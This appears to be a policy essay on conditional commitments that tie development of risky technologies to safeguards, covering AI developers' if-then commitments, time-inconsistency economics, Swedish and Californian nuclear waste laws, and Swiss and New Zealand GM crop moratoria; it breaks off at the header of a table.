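# Conditional commitments that tie further development of a risky technology to mitigation

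## What a conditional commitment is and why it is hard to keep

A conditional commitment is a promise or rule that work on a risky technology may continue only if stated safeguards are in place. Sweden wrote one into its nuclear law in 1977, research funders and treaty negotiators have used them since, and companies developing artificial intelligence began publishing their own in 2023. Such commitments appeal because people who disagree about how dangerous a technology is can still agree on what must be ready before the danger arrives, and nobody has to stop work today. They become hard to keep later, if the safeguards are late and waiting has become expensive.

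Suppose a university wants to build a laboratory that may one day study dangerous viruses, and its neighbours object. The university promises to stop any project there that comes to involve an airborne virus until a sealed ventilation system has passed inspection. The neighbours drop their objection, and the university builds the laboratory.

The trigger of this promise, the event that brings the duty into force, is the arrival of an airborne virus in a project. The condition is what someone must show before work resumes, in this case that the ventilation passes inspection. The ventilation itself is the mitigation, meaning a measure that lowers the risk (in climate policy the same word means cuts in emissions). The judge is whoever decides whether the ventilation passes, and it matters a good deal whether that is a city inspector or the university's own safety office. The default is what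 happens if nobody makes a decision. If the inspector never turns up, the project might stay stopped, which hurts the university, or it might restart after ninety days, which puts the neighbours at risk.

Many commitments also include terms that let the promisor leave them or that end them. An escape clause lets the promisor depart from the commitment in named circumstances, such as a declared epidemic. A sunset clause makes the rule expire on a set date unless someone renews it. A moratorium is any temporary halt, whether it ends on a date, when someone meets a condition, or by a new decision. A conditional commitment can therefore produce a moratorium, but many moratoria are unconditional.

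A flat ban differs from a conditional commitment because nothing the university could install would lift it. An ordinary licence has conditions, but the applicant can usually meet them with known equipment and procedures. A conditional commitment typically concerns a danger that has not appeared and a safeguard that may not exist yet. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) argues that such a commitment is worth its complexity only where the safeguard is costly or needs long preparation, because if quick, cheap measures would remove a risk, a developer can simply take them. A statement of intent is weaker than a conditional commitment because it describes good conduct without stopping anything. The promises that the White House secured from 15 AI companies in 2023 were close to statements of intent. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments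 to the White House?* (2025) reports that the companies said they intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

A conditional commitment can work as a ban or a statement of intent, however it is worded. It works as a ban if nobody can meet the condition, and as a statement of intent if whoever judges the condition always decides that it has been met.

### If-then commitments in AI policy

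In AI policy, a conditional commitment is usually called an "if-then commitment". Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that credits the term to another paper. The developer names a dangerous capability and the safeguards it requires, and promises that no model will have the capability without the safeguards, even if that means delaying deployment or development.

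In Karnofsky's worked example, the trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model that could coach a malicious person to a substantial chance (for instance, above 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer with such a model may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky took this to mean, in practice, pausing development once there are warning signs.

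Someone who expects a given capability next year and someone who expects it never to arrive could sign the same commitment. The first would expect to need real safeguards soon, while the second would expect to pay for little beyond testing. Karnofsky acknowledged that voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he looked to regulation and outside auditors in the long run. He also suggested an escape clause for when a developer outside the scheme is close to building models more capable than those of the company that made the commitment.

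A commitment is also hard to keep if its trigger is vague. Karnofsky's later paper noted that company policies of the time used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which leave a lot of room for interpretation when somebody has to design a test. He proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle. One example is testing whether the model can walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as producing the weapon of concern. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous capability, but there would be no practical way left to check, so the developer should arguably act as if the trigger had occurred. Vague triggers cause the same problem for other technologies, because they let whoever interprets them decide whether they have been met.

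If-then commitments are now a key part of safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI developers state which model capabilities call for which safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how, in 2025, several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models, some because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. This is evidence that such commitments can change what developers do, but it only shows them adding safeguards that were more or less ready, which is easier than stopping work because a safeguard is not ready.

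### Time inconsistency

A conditional commitment can be hard to keep because a promise worth making today may not be worth keeping when it falls due. Economists have studied this problem for decades and call it time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the classic statement of the problem, includes the example of a flood plain where the best outcome is that nobody builds houses. Once houses are there, however, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. If the government announces that it will never build any, people who understand its position don't believe it, so they build houses and the government then builds the levees. If the government could bind itself, nobody would build houses there and it wouldn't need the levees.

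This can happen even when those involved act in good faith and think clearly. The government wants what is best for its citizens at every step. But by the time it chooses, others have already made their decision, so it no longer considers how its choice could influence them. The university is in the same position, because once the building stands, it already has the neighbours' consent that its promise secured.

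The loss can be a pure one. A worked case appears in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper to the pair's Nobel prize. A government would like unemployment below its natural rate u, and it can get there only by surprising people with inflation. It promises zero inflation. Once employers and workers have fixed wages on that basis, a little inflation lowers real wages and creates jobs, so the government is tempted to inflate. Everybody foresees this and builds it into wages in advance. Inflation settles at

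π = α(1 − k)u/γ

where α measures how strongly surprise inflation cuts unemployment, k is the fraction of the natural rate that the government is aiming for (less than 1), and γ is the weight it puts on avoiding inflation. Unemployment stays at u, exactly where it would have been under a kept promise. The country has the inflation and no extra jobs.

The formula also shows why delegation, the best known remedy, might work. As the Academy recounts, the economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 for handing monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Such a banker has a higher γ, which lowers π. The laboratory could likewise let a city inspector judge the ventilation, because the inspector loses no grant money while the project is idle.

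Penalties directly give the promisor a reason to keep a commitment. Later economists designed incentive contracts for central bankers, and a fine or a forfeited deposit can give a university a similar incentive. States often have nobody to fine them. One substitute is issue linkage, which means making one's conduct on one issue depend on what others do on another. A government that would otherwise break an arms promise may hesitate if it would also lose a trade agreement.

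Reputation can help make a commitment credible without a formal rule. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) considered a policymaker who faces the same public repeatedly and so has a reason to stay credible. In their example, the result is a weighted average of the outcomes under the ideal rule and under no commitment, and it moves toward the no-commitment outcome when the policymaker discounts the future heavily. A government in its last months, or a company running out of money, presumably does so.

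Kydland and Prescott preferred what lawyers would call entrenchment. They wanted rules simple enough that a departure from them would be obvious, and institutions that made the rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". They suggested, as one possibility, that Congress legislate rules that would take effect only after two years. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that a simple rule cannot respond to unforeseen events and may do worse than discretion. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written after he had led a rewriting of the AI company Anthropic's safety framework, makes much the same objection about AI. He argues that a rigid promise makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if its drafters anticipated the future well, but harder to do the right thing if they did not. This seems correct, but anyone who wanted to escape a burdensome promise would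 argue the same, so it matters who decides whether the drafters were wrong.

### A small model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the trigger has occurred and the safeguard is not ready. Let W be the cost of waiting to the promisor, D the expected harm that waiting avoids, s the share of that harm that the promisor would bear, and R the penalty for breaking the promise, whether in fines, lost reputation or anything else. Waiting costs the promisor W and spares it s·D. Going ahead costs it R. So it keeps the promise only if

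W ≤ s·D + R

If W = 10, D = 20, s = 0.1 and R = 5, the right-hand side is 2 + 5 = 7. Since W exceeds 7, the university breaks its promise. It does so even though waiting would prevent twice as much harm as it costs, because nine tenths of that harm would fall on other people. The university would have just enough reason to keep its promise if the penalty were 8, if liability rules raised its share of the harm from a tenth to a quarter, or if a step such as ordering the ventilation early cut the cost of waiting to 7.

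The inequality leaves out what the university gained by making the promise, and including that gain shows the problem of time inconsistency. Suppose the laboratory is worth 12 to the university if it never waits. If it waits when it should, it ends up with 12 − 10 + 2 = 4, which is still better than having no laboratory. If it breaks the promise, it ends up with 12 − 5 = 7. Neighbours who can do this arithmetic will refuse their consent, and the university will get nothing. If the penalty is 9 instead of 5, breaking the promise leaves the university with only 3, so it would wait. The neighbours can see this and will consent, and the university gets its laboratory and ends up with 4. A promisor can therefore gain by raising the penalty for breaking its own promise.

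With R = 9 the promise holds, by a margin of 1. The table starts from there and changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | W | s·D | R | s·D + R | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 | Broken |
| Penalty raised to 9 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 11 | Kept |
| Then a crisis raises W to 15 | 15 | 2 | 9 | 11 | Broken |
| Or a new government lowers R to 4 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Broken |
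| Or a rival goes ahead and D falls to 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 | Broken |

In the crisis, an epidemic makes the stalled project far more valuable, so W rises from 10 to 15. Whether breaking the promise is then a mistake depends on a different comparison, between W and D, the harm that waiting avoids. If W counts everyone's losses from waiting, waiting is still worth it at 15, because D is 20. If W were 25, waiting would no longer be worth it, and a penalty heavy enough to make the university keep its promise would do damage. A good escape clause would release the university when W is 25 but not when it is 15. Such a clause is hard to write, and harder still if the university itself declares the emergency.

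W can also rise because the technology succeeds. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call one obstacle the "power shift" problem. A penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a country once the technology has made it much richer and stronger. An aggressive government could therefore promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its promise.

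The new government in the fourth row (or, for the university, a new president) did not make the promise, so fewer people will blame it for dropping the promise. Kydland and Prescott observed that a change of administration immediately changes what people expect of future policy. Patell and Guest describe a related "type shift" problem. Standard theories of signalling assume that a state's underlying aims stay fixed, so that a sacrifice today is evidence of how the state will act later, but the people in charge change, and so do the aims of those who stay. It therefore matters what R consists of. A fine set by statute still applies after the minister who proposed it has left office, at least until someone repeals the statute, but the minister's personal reputation for keeping promises no longer supports the commitment.

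When the rival laboratory begins the same experiments, the virus may escape from there whether or not the university waits, so D, the harm that waiting avoids, falls from 20 to 5. The right-hand side drops by only 1.5, because the university was counting only a tenth of the harm, but this is enough to break the promise because its margin was thin. For a promisor with a small s, the argument that waiting has become pointless should carry rather little weight in its own calculation, however prominent it is in the public explanation.

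What a rival mostly does, I would guess in most real cases, is raise W, because whoever waits loses ground.

 

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models pauses in AI development by two countries, using illustrative numbers. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there are fewer left to pick up as the gap closes. The leader can therefore pause alone for a while before it loses the lead. If both countries pause, neither openly falls behind, but each could advance in secret, and a secret advance takes less time as computing power grows. In Gan's example, a voluntary agreement can last about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. This time limit is a problem for any promise to wait until a safeguard is ready, since nobody may know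 when that will be.

### What others believe

The bindingness of a commitment is how hard it is, legally and practically, for the promisor to break or rewrite it. Its credibility is how likely the promisor is to keep it when keeping it is costly. Its perceived bindingness is how binding other people believe it to be. Many writers merge credibility with perceived bindingness. Patell and Guest, for instance, call a commitment credible when adversaries believe that the promisor will uphold it. Separating the two is useful because outsiders cannot observe W or R, so they have to guess, and they act on that guess long before any trigger occurs.

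People act on what they expect others to do, so a commitment can change their behaviour before it is tested. Expectations can affect whether companies invest. In 1977, Kydland and Prescott suspected that companies were holding back from new sources of oil because they expected future price controls. A commitment can also lead people to drop their opposition, as the laboratory's neighbours did, which left them with less reason to press the city for a law. It might even prevent an attack. Patell and Guest worry that a government might attack first if it expected the United States to turn powerful AI against it. That government need not be certain of American restraint to hold back. It may only need enough confidence to prefer waiting to war.

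Misjudging the promise does harm in either direction. If the neighbours overrate it, they give up their bargaining power for a penalty of 5 and find this out when the virus arrives. Something like this happened with Anthropic's promise to pause. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that many people took that promise to be binding despite an escape clause in a footnote. If the neighbours underrate a promise that would hold, they block a laboratory that would have been safe. Between rivals, the side that waits bears the full disadvantage of waiting while the other side, unconvinced, carries on.

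Belief in a promise also raises the penalty for breaking it, because more people rely on the promise and will be angry if the promisor drops it. A promise that everyone thinks is firm therefore becomes somewhat firmer, while a promisor that keeps drawing attention to its exits reduces the penalty for using them. The effect depends on the disappointed people still being able to penalize the promisor. Customers can leave and legislators can regulate, but neighbours who consented to a laboratory can't withhold that consent once it is built.

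## Nuclear waste laws in Sweden and California

In the 1970s Sweden and California each passed a law that made new nuclear reactors conditional on a solution for their waste. Spent fuel, the used fuel removed from a reactor, stays radioactive for many thousands of years, and no country then had a permanent place to put it. Sweden's law, passed in 1977, kept finished reactors idle for a while, and then six more reactors started up. California's law, passed in 1976, stopped utilities from beginning new projects, and no reactor that needed the law's required finding on waste disposal has been built there since. One explanation for the difference is that Sweden accepted a plan for disposal, while California required an actual solution, which only the federal government could provide. This is largely right, but it leaves out who judged the Swedish plan and how much it cost to keep the finished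 reactors idle.

### The bargain behind the Stipulation Act

Until about 1970, hardly anyone in Swedish politics worried about nuclear waste. *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* (2007), a study for the country's nuclear inspectorate, says government inquiries had assured politicians that foreign plants would reprocess the fuel and take care of what was left. Reprocessing separates uranium and plutonium, which can go into new fuel, from the intensely radioactive high-level waste. In 1972 Birgitta Hambraeus, a member of parliament for the Centre Party, asked the industry minister whether it was morally defensible to produce material that later generations would have to guard indefinitely. He replied that there was no internationally agreed method of final disposal, but a committee was looking into it.

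The Centre Party took up the issue. Its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, promised in the 1976 election campaign to stop the expansion of nuclear power, and he became prime minister in the first non-socialist government for 44 years. His coalition partners, the Liberals and the Conservatives, wanted more reactors. According to *"Solving" The High-level Waste Problem*, an account by the Swedish anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen, these partners would not let the Centre Party into the coalition until it agreed to the start of the already built Barsebäck 2 reactor. In return, the party got to appoint the energy minister. The coalition agreed to set a condition for later reactors, which the Centre Party could see as a way to stop them and its partners could see as a problem for the industry to solve.

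Parliament passed the Stipulation Act in April 1977. If a reactor's owner had not applied for final approval by October 1976, the act barred the owner from loading fuel without special permission from the government. To qualify, the owner had to either produce a contract for reprocessing and show what would happen to the resulting waste, or show how the spent fuel would be disposed of without reprocessing. Either way, the owner must have "demonstrated how and where an absolutely safe final storage" could be achieved, in the translation given in KBS's *Safe Handling and Storage of High Level Radioactive Waste* (1979).

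*Swedish Nuclear Waste Efforts* (Rydberg, 1981) reports that the explanatory text accompanying the act warned against a "draconian" reading of the phrase "absolutely safe". Read literally, the phrase would have made the act a ban, since no engineer can promise absolute safety for a hundred thousand years. Jan Rydberg was a professor at Chalmers University of Technology who worked on the matter for both the industry and the government. He and a fellow reviewer proposed that "absolutely safe" should mean that neither extreme events nor slow leaks would ever expose anyone to more radiation than the limit recommended by the International Commission on Radiological Protection. This replaced an impossible standard with one that could be checked by calculation. By Rydberg's account, owners could meet the requirement that safety be "demonstrated" by supplying information detailed enough for a safety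 evaluation, without building or operating anything.

Much of the softening that critics later blamed on the government was therefore possible from the beginning. The Centre Party's voters may not have known this.

When the act came into force, six reactors were operating. According to the inspectorate's study, four more were under construction and three were planned. Time inconsistency was an immediate problem because two of the four, Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1, were nearly finished, so keeping to a strict reading of the act became expensive almost as soon as it was law.

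### A plan in under a year

The power companies set up a joint project in December 1976, before parliament had acted but as soon as the new government's intentions were clear. They called it KBS, from the Swedish for nuclear fuel safety. Rydberg puts the cost of two idle reactors at $1–2 million a week. He also mentions a psychological motive: the companies wanted to show that the waste problem was solvable before most of the public decided that it wasn't.

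A management group of about 20 people hired some 450 experts from 70 institutions. They had no time for basic research, so they relied on materials and techniques whose properties were already known. KBS published its first report, KBS-1, in December 1977 and its second, KBS-2, the following June. The two reports together cost about $15 million, as much as the idle reactors would have cost the companies in two to four months.

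KBS-1 followed the reprocessing route. A foreign plant would reprocess the fuel, melt the high-level waste into glass and send it back to Sweden in steel cylinders in the 1990s. After about 30 years of cooling, each cylinder would get a 10-centimetre lead casing and a thin outer layer of titanium. Machines would then lower it into a hole in the floor of a tunnel 500 metres down in the bedrock and surround it with sand and bentonite, a clay that lets very little water through. KBS-2 was much the same plan for unreprocessed fuel, with an outer layer of copper 20 centimetres thick.

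KBS based its argument for safety on a long calculation. It assumed that groundwater would get through the casing after 1,000 years, although it expected the casing to last much longer. It then estimated how fast the water would dissolve the glass, how long the water would take to pass through the rock, how much of the radioactive material would stick to the rock, and how much would end up in a well, a lake or the Baltic Sea. In one version, the glass dissolved over 30,000 years and the water took 400 years to pass through the rock. Even in the most pessimistic case, the calculated doses to people living nearby were below those from natural radiation. The method could still show safety if an assumption about one barrier was wrong, as long as the other barriers held, but it needed a large body of rock with few cracks.

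The reprocessing route also required a contract. According to *Radioactive Waste From Nuclear Power Plants* (Johansson and Steen, 1978), the application for Ringhals 3 contained the KBS-1 report and contracts under which Cogema, a French state company, would reprocess Swedish fuel at La Hague. Ringhals 3 already had approval under the older laws on atomic energy and radiation protection, so the Stipulation Act was the only remaining obstacle. The applicant was the Swedish State Power Board, so the government was judging whether a state-owned reactor met the condition.

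### From refusal to approval

The government asked Rydberg and John Winchester, of Florida State University, to agree on which parts of KBS-1 were scientifically certain. They wrote more than 200 pages, in which they praised the use of several barriers and questioned, among other things, whether Sweden had a large enough body of sufficiently tight rock. They could not agree on a conclusion. Rydberg thought the design guaranteed that leaks would add no more radioactivity to nearby wells than the surrounding granite already had. Winchester thought the design had too many uncertainties to meet the act.

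Most other reviewers accepted KBS's claims about the glass and the canisters, and their doubts were mainly about the rock. Some geologists were not convinced that future ice ages would leave the groundwater undisturbed. The energy minister ordered a further review, *Radioactive waste from nuclear power* (1978), which recalculated the doses using different assumptions from KBS's. According to the inspectorate's study, the disagreement among experts made it important for politicians to pick the "right" expert.

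The government refused permission in the autumn of 1978, on 5 October according to KBS. KBS gives the only ground as the lack of proof that a suitable rock formation large enough for the waste was available. The government accepted the rest of the method. Few people saw the refusal as a conditional commitment working as intended, though on paper it was. Folkkampanjen describes a press conference at which the Conservative leader, smiling, declared the reactors 99 percent ready to start, while journalists accused Fälldin of having capitulated. It also alleges that a Liberal and a Conservative politician had secretly worked out the decision with someone from KBS. This account comes from a committed opponent of nuclear power and deserves some caution, but the Centre Party was angry, and the coalition collapsed in October.

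After a Liberal minority government took over, the nuclear inspectorate had to decide whether the rock was suitable. The companies drilled test holes at Sternö in southern Sweden. According to Folkkampanjen, seven of the eight geologists supervising the work concluded that the rock was unsuitable. The inspectorate's board, most of whose members were politicians, nevertheless voted that the application met the act. "The importance of the rock barrier must not be exaggerated," it wrote, as long as the other barriers worked. It approved a part of Sternö where nobody had drilled, and critics spoke of "political boreholes". *Model or Muddle?*, an academic chapter on Swedish waste policy, agrees that the drilling had found no crack-free rock and that the approved part had no known cracks because it had not been tested.

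The board's reasoning had some basis. Weaker rock may be tolerable if several barriers protect the waste, and the United States National Academy of Sciences, reviewing KBS-2, found the existence of at least one adequate site in Sweden "reasonably assured". But the Academy also wrote that nobody had conclusively demonstrated that such a site existed, and the act required owners to show where the waste would go.

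The new government approved KBS-1 in the first half of 1979 (Rydberg says March, Folkkampanjen June). By then a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had suffered a serious accident, and the Swedish parties had agreed to hold a referendum. A temporary law stopped owners from fuelling any new reactor in the meantime, even one with a permit. In March 1980, 58 percent of voters chose one of the options that allowed up to 12 reactors, and 39 percent voted against. Parliament then decided to let six more reactors start and to phase out nuclear power by 2010.

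Four of the six reactors, Ringhals 3 and 4 and Forsmark 1 and 2, got permission on the basis of KBS-1. When the Social Democrats returned to power in 1982, the last two, Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3, still needed it. The new energy minister declared that the government would never fuel them under the Stipulation Act because nothing could be guaranteed to be absolutely safe, which implied that the first four could not have met the Act's requirement either.

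In 1984, Parliament replaced the act with the Act on Nuclear Activities, which dropped the word "absolutely" and required owners to handle and dispose of their waste safely and to submit a research programme for review every three years. The last two reactors received permission to load fuel that June, based on a more developed design called KBS-3. Sweden had six operating reactors in 1977 and 12 by 1985.

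### Watered down, or the start of a serious programme?

Folkkampanjen concluded that "completely safe" had become "safe enough". The history of the design supports this, perhaps more than the quarrel over the boreholes does. Around 1980 the industry and the government turned away from reprocessing, which was expensive and which the United States discouraged for fear of nuclear proliferation. So the government had let four reactors start on the basis of a disposal plan that Sweden was giving up. The owners had shown how and where they could store vitrified waste from reprocessing, but most of that waste would never be produced.

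The inspectorate's study is much more favourable. Before 1977 the Swedish industry could wait and rely on other countries. The act took that option away, and the study credits it with making Sweden a world leader in waste management. The IAEA's *Radioactive waste management* likewise reports that the industry had mainly been thinking about reprocessing until the law made it clear that waste needed more attention. In an outside review, the National Academy of Sciences agreed that a repository of the KBS-2 type would not leak at unacceptable rates, provided it was properly sited and well built. Sweden opened a central store for spent fuel in 1985 and a repository for short-lived waste in 1988.

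Both verdicts can be true, since one is about whether the government applied the condition honestly and the other is about what the industry did to meet it. It is harder to say how much of the programme would have existed without the act, because the committee appointed in 1972 had already proposed burying the waste in bedrock, in a form quite similar to KBS-1, before the act passed. The act clearly sped up the work and led to an organisation whose members had a strong reason to finish it.

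The condition on starting reactors put much less pressure on their owners once the reactors were running, because the government had nothing left to withhold. After that, the waste programme depended on other rules. A 1981 law made reactor owners pay into a state-controlled fund for every kilowatt-hour they produced, initially about a twelfth of the price of electricity, and the 1984 act introduced the reviews every three years. *Model or Muddle?* criticises nearly everything else in the Swedish system but attributes the results largely to this financing. A condition on starting can get a programme going, but the programme seems to need something like a levy to last for decades.

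The KBS-2 timetable that Rydberg reproduces has the first canisters going underground in 2020, but the industry's waste company, SKB, did not apply to build a repository at Forsmark until March 2011. By then researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm were arguing that water corrodes copper even without oxygen, which, if true at the rates they suggested, would undermine the case for copper canisters. The regulator kept asking SKB for more information. The government granted the licence on 27 January 2022, nearly 45 years after the Stipulation Act, and SKB (2022) put the investment at about 19 billion kronor.

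The Government of Sweden explained in *Final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (2022) that, after the licence, a court still had to issue a permit and set its conditions, and the radiation safety authority would then review the work stage by stage. The court granted the permit in October 2024, and SKB broke ground in January 2025. The first fuel is not due to go underground until the late 2030s.

Meanwhile, the amount of waste has become open-ended again. Parliament voted in 2010 to let new reactors replace old ones, and the change took effect in January 2011. A government proposal, *En mer ändamålsenlig prövning av kärntekniska anläggningar*, planned to take effect in June 2026, would have the government assess whether a nuclear facility's advantages outweigh its drawbacks. The 1977 Stipulation Act, at least on paper, did not let the benefits of a reactor's electricity make up for a missing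 waste plan.

### California's condition and the Supreme Court

A company that wants to build a power plant in California needs a certificate from the state's Energy Commission. In 1976 the legislature barred the commission from certifying new nuclear plants until it found that "there exists a demonstrated technology or means" for the permanent disposal of high-level waste, and that the responsible federal agency had approved it. The wording appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The commission had to send any such finding to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days, during which either house could reject it. If a house rejected the finding and the commission reaffirmed it, the legislature had another 100 days to void it by statute.

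A separate section required the commission to check, for each plant, that there would be room to store the spent fuel temporarily when needed.

The law took effect long before any reactor was ready to start. A new plant needed 12 to 14 years of planning, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million on one project before it even filed the first notice. In 1978 Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison sued to invalidate the law. An engineer who lost his job when a company abandoned a planned reactor sued separately. A trial court found that without the required findings from the commission, further investment in nuclear plants was "an unreasonable risk".

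They had a promising argument, because under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 the federal government regulates radiation safety, and a state cannot add its own safety rules for building and running reactors. California answered that its concern was money. If there was nowhere to send spent fuel, the storage pools at the reactors would fill up, the reactors might have to shut down, and the state's electricity customers would be left with expensive plants they couldn't rely on.

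The trial court sided with the utilities, but an appeals court reversed the ruling, and in April 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the moratorium. It reasoned that Congress had always divided authority over nuclear power, leaving the states to decide whether they needed a plant and could afford it, and it accepted California's stated economic purpose. The utilities had also argued that the law conflicted with federal policy, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, had decided to continue licensing reactors while the waste problem remained unsolved. The Court saw no conflict because permission to build a reactor does not oblige anyone to build one, so a utility could comply with both the state law and the federal policy. It also rejected the argument that California was frustrating the national goal of developing nuclear power, because Congress had not wanted this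 "at all costs". The decision was unanimous and, according to *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983), surprised many observers.

The ruling meant that whether a court upheld a condition could depend on the stated reason for it. If California's legislators had required "absolutely safe" storage, as Sweden's had, the court would probably have struck down their law.

Reactors that were already under construction in 1976, such as the two at Diablo Canyon, started operating in the 1980s. No company has built a new one in California since. The law made this very likely, but it may not have been the only cause, because utilities in the rest of the United States also ordered almost no reactors for decades after the late 1970s. Evidence from the lawsuit about the law's effect is mixed. The trial court found that the two companies would revive their plans if the provisions were struck down,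 but the companies told the Supreme Court that they would not build in California again until most of the state's certification system had been struck down.

The United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power plants. But California's legislators can change the law, and some have tried. Assembly Bill 305, introduced in 2025, proposed to exempt small modular reactors from it, compact designs that factories could mass-produce.

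### Was it the plan or the judge?

If California's wording had applied in Sweden, the six reactors probably could not have started. Parliament had meant to shut down all the reactors by 2010, but Sweden had no licensed repository until 2022. The industry might have worked faster under a stricter rule, but it probably would not have finished in the time it takes to build a reactor. This is strong evidence that it mattered whether the law required a plan or an accomplished fact, regardless of who judged compliance.

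That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Swedish condition held for some months. In October 1978 the government had a complete plan and still refused permission because it lacked proof about the rock. Folkkampanjen argues that real proof would have required digging down 500 metres and tunnelling from there, which would have taken years. A Centre Party government that took this view could have kept the reactors empty throughout. By the following summer the act still had the same wording, and the new drilling had, if anything, made the rock look worse, but a different government was now judging whether the condition was met.

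California's legislators were less exposed to this. The phrase "demonstrated technology" is somewhat open to interpretation, and an Energy Commission that wanted reactors could conceivably have applied it to a well-tested canister. But the commission could not have supplied the federal approval, and it would still have had to get its finding past both houses of the legislature. A pro-nuclear majority could have repealed the law, but only openly, whereas Sweden started the first four reactors without repealing its act.

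The cost of waiting also differed. Sweden had finished reactors that were losing money every week, and the state was one of the owners. In California, the cost fell mostly on plants that nobody had begun to build. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, particularly since all of them made the Swedish condition easier to get around. Still, a legislator who wants such a condition to last would do well to impose it before anyone has built what it is meant to restrict.

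California's firmness had another drawback. The Swedish companies could meet their condition by their own efforts, and they put 450 experts to work on it within a year. Pacific Gas & Electric could not meet California's condition itself, because developing and licensing disposal technology was a federal matter, so it hired lawyers instead. Only the federal government could have met the condition, and it had little reason to hurry because none of its own reactors stood idle as a result.

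## Pauses on genetically modified crops in Switzerland and New Zealand, and what expiry dates do

The Swedish and Californian laws had no expiry dates, so each stayed in force until someone met its condition or legislators changed it. New Zealand and Switzerland set expiry dates when they paused genetically modified (GM) crops in the early 2000s. Both pauses were supposed to allow time for research and new rules. New Zealand's pause lapsed on schedule in October 2003. Switzerland's was due to end in 2010, but parliament has extended it five times, most recently to the end of 2030.

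### New Zealand lets its pause lapse

New Zealand's government appointed a Royal Commission on Genetic Modification in 2000, and industry and research bodies agreed to hold back applications for releases while it worked. The commission received more than 10,000 submissions from the public. In its report of July 2001, it rejected the idea of a country free of GM organisms and advised the government to keep its options open and manage the risks case by case. It also found that the law let the regulator approve a contained field trial or an unrestricted release, but nothing in between. The commission proposed a category of "conditional release", which would let the regulator allow a crop with restrictions, such as limits on where farmers could grow it.

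The Labour-led government, which relied on the Green Party's votes in parliament, added a further pause that the commission had not asked for. A 2002 amendment to the law on new organisms created a "restricted period", ending on 29 October 2003, in which the regulator could not approve releases, with narrow exceptions such as some medicines. Contained field trials could continue. During the pause, the government planned to commission research on environmental and economic effects, get advice on who should pay if a GM crop damaged a neighbour's business, set up a council on the ethical and cultural questions, and legislate for conditional release.

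Most of this was ready in time, though parliament passed the new rules only weeks before the period ended. The pause would have ended even if the rules had been late, because the date was the only condition the act set for ending it.

Before the July 2002 election, the Greens announced that they would not support a government that let the pause lapse. Labour won and found another partner, so it did not need the Greens' support. In October 2003 well over 10,000 people marched through Auckland to demand an extension, and a group called Mothers Against Genetic Engineering put up billboards of a naked woman with four breasts attached to a milking machine. The pause would still expire unless the government passed a law to extend it.

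Nobody has grown a GM crop commercially in New Zealand, even after the pause ended. The first release that the regulator approved under the new category, in 2008, was a horse flu vaccine. Applicants still faced a demanding approval process, some local councils added restrictions, and exporters worried about how overseas customers would react. In December 2024 a later government introduced a bill to make approvals easier, which suggests that it saw the ordinary rules as the real obstacle. The end of the pause therefore mattered less than the protesters had feared, at least for the next two decades.

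### Switzerland renews its pause five times

On 27 November 2005, about 56 percent of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium, against the advice of both the government and parliament. The government thought the existing Gene Technology Act was strict enough, according to *Das Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* (2026) by Isliker, Fischer and Hettich, three legal scholars at St. Gallen. Under that act, a GM plant must go through the laboratory and then field trials before it reaches the market, and it may enter each new stage only if there is enough evidence that the risks of that stage are acceptable. The act was already a conditional commitment, and the moratorium blocked the last stage, the market, regardless of the evidence.

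The Swiss moratorium stops commercial planting but not field trials or the sale of GM food and animal feed, as the federal biosafety commission explains in *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021), a government dispatch to parliament, research was exempted so that scientists could study risks and benefits before the moratorium ran out. But the moratorium's sponsors mainly wanted to let Swiss farmers market their produce as GM-free and to respect the wishes of a public that mostly disliked GM food.

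The research went ahead under a national programme, NFP 59, which studied the benefits and risks of GM plants from 2007 to 2011. Its steering group concluded in 2012 that GM plants do not in principle carry higher risks than conventionally bred ones, since any breeding method can produce a harmful plant. It recommended that regulators assess the plant and how farmers would use it, regardless of the breeding method. Parliament still extended the moratorium the following year, according to a later document from the Swiss Federal Administration.

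The reasons for the extensions changed over the years:

| Decision | New end date | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
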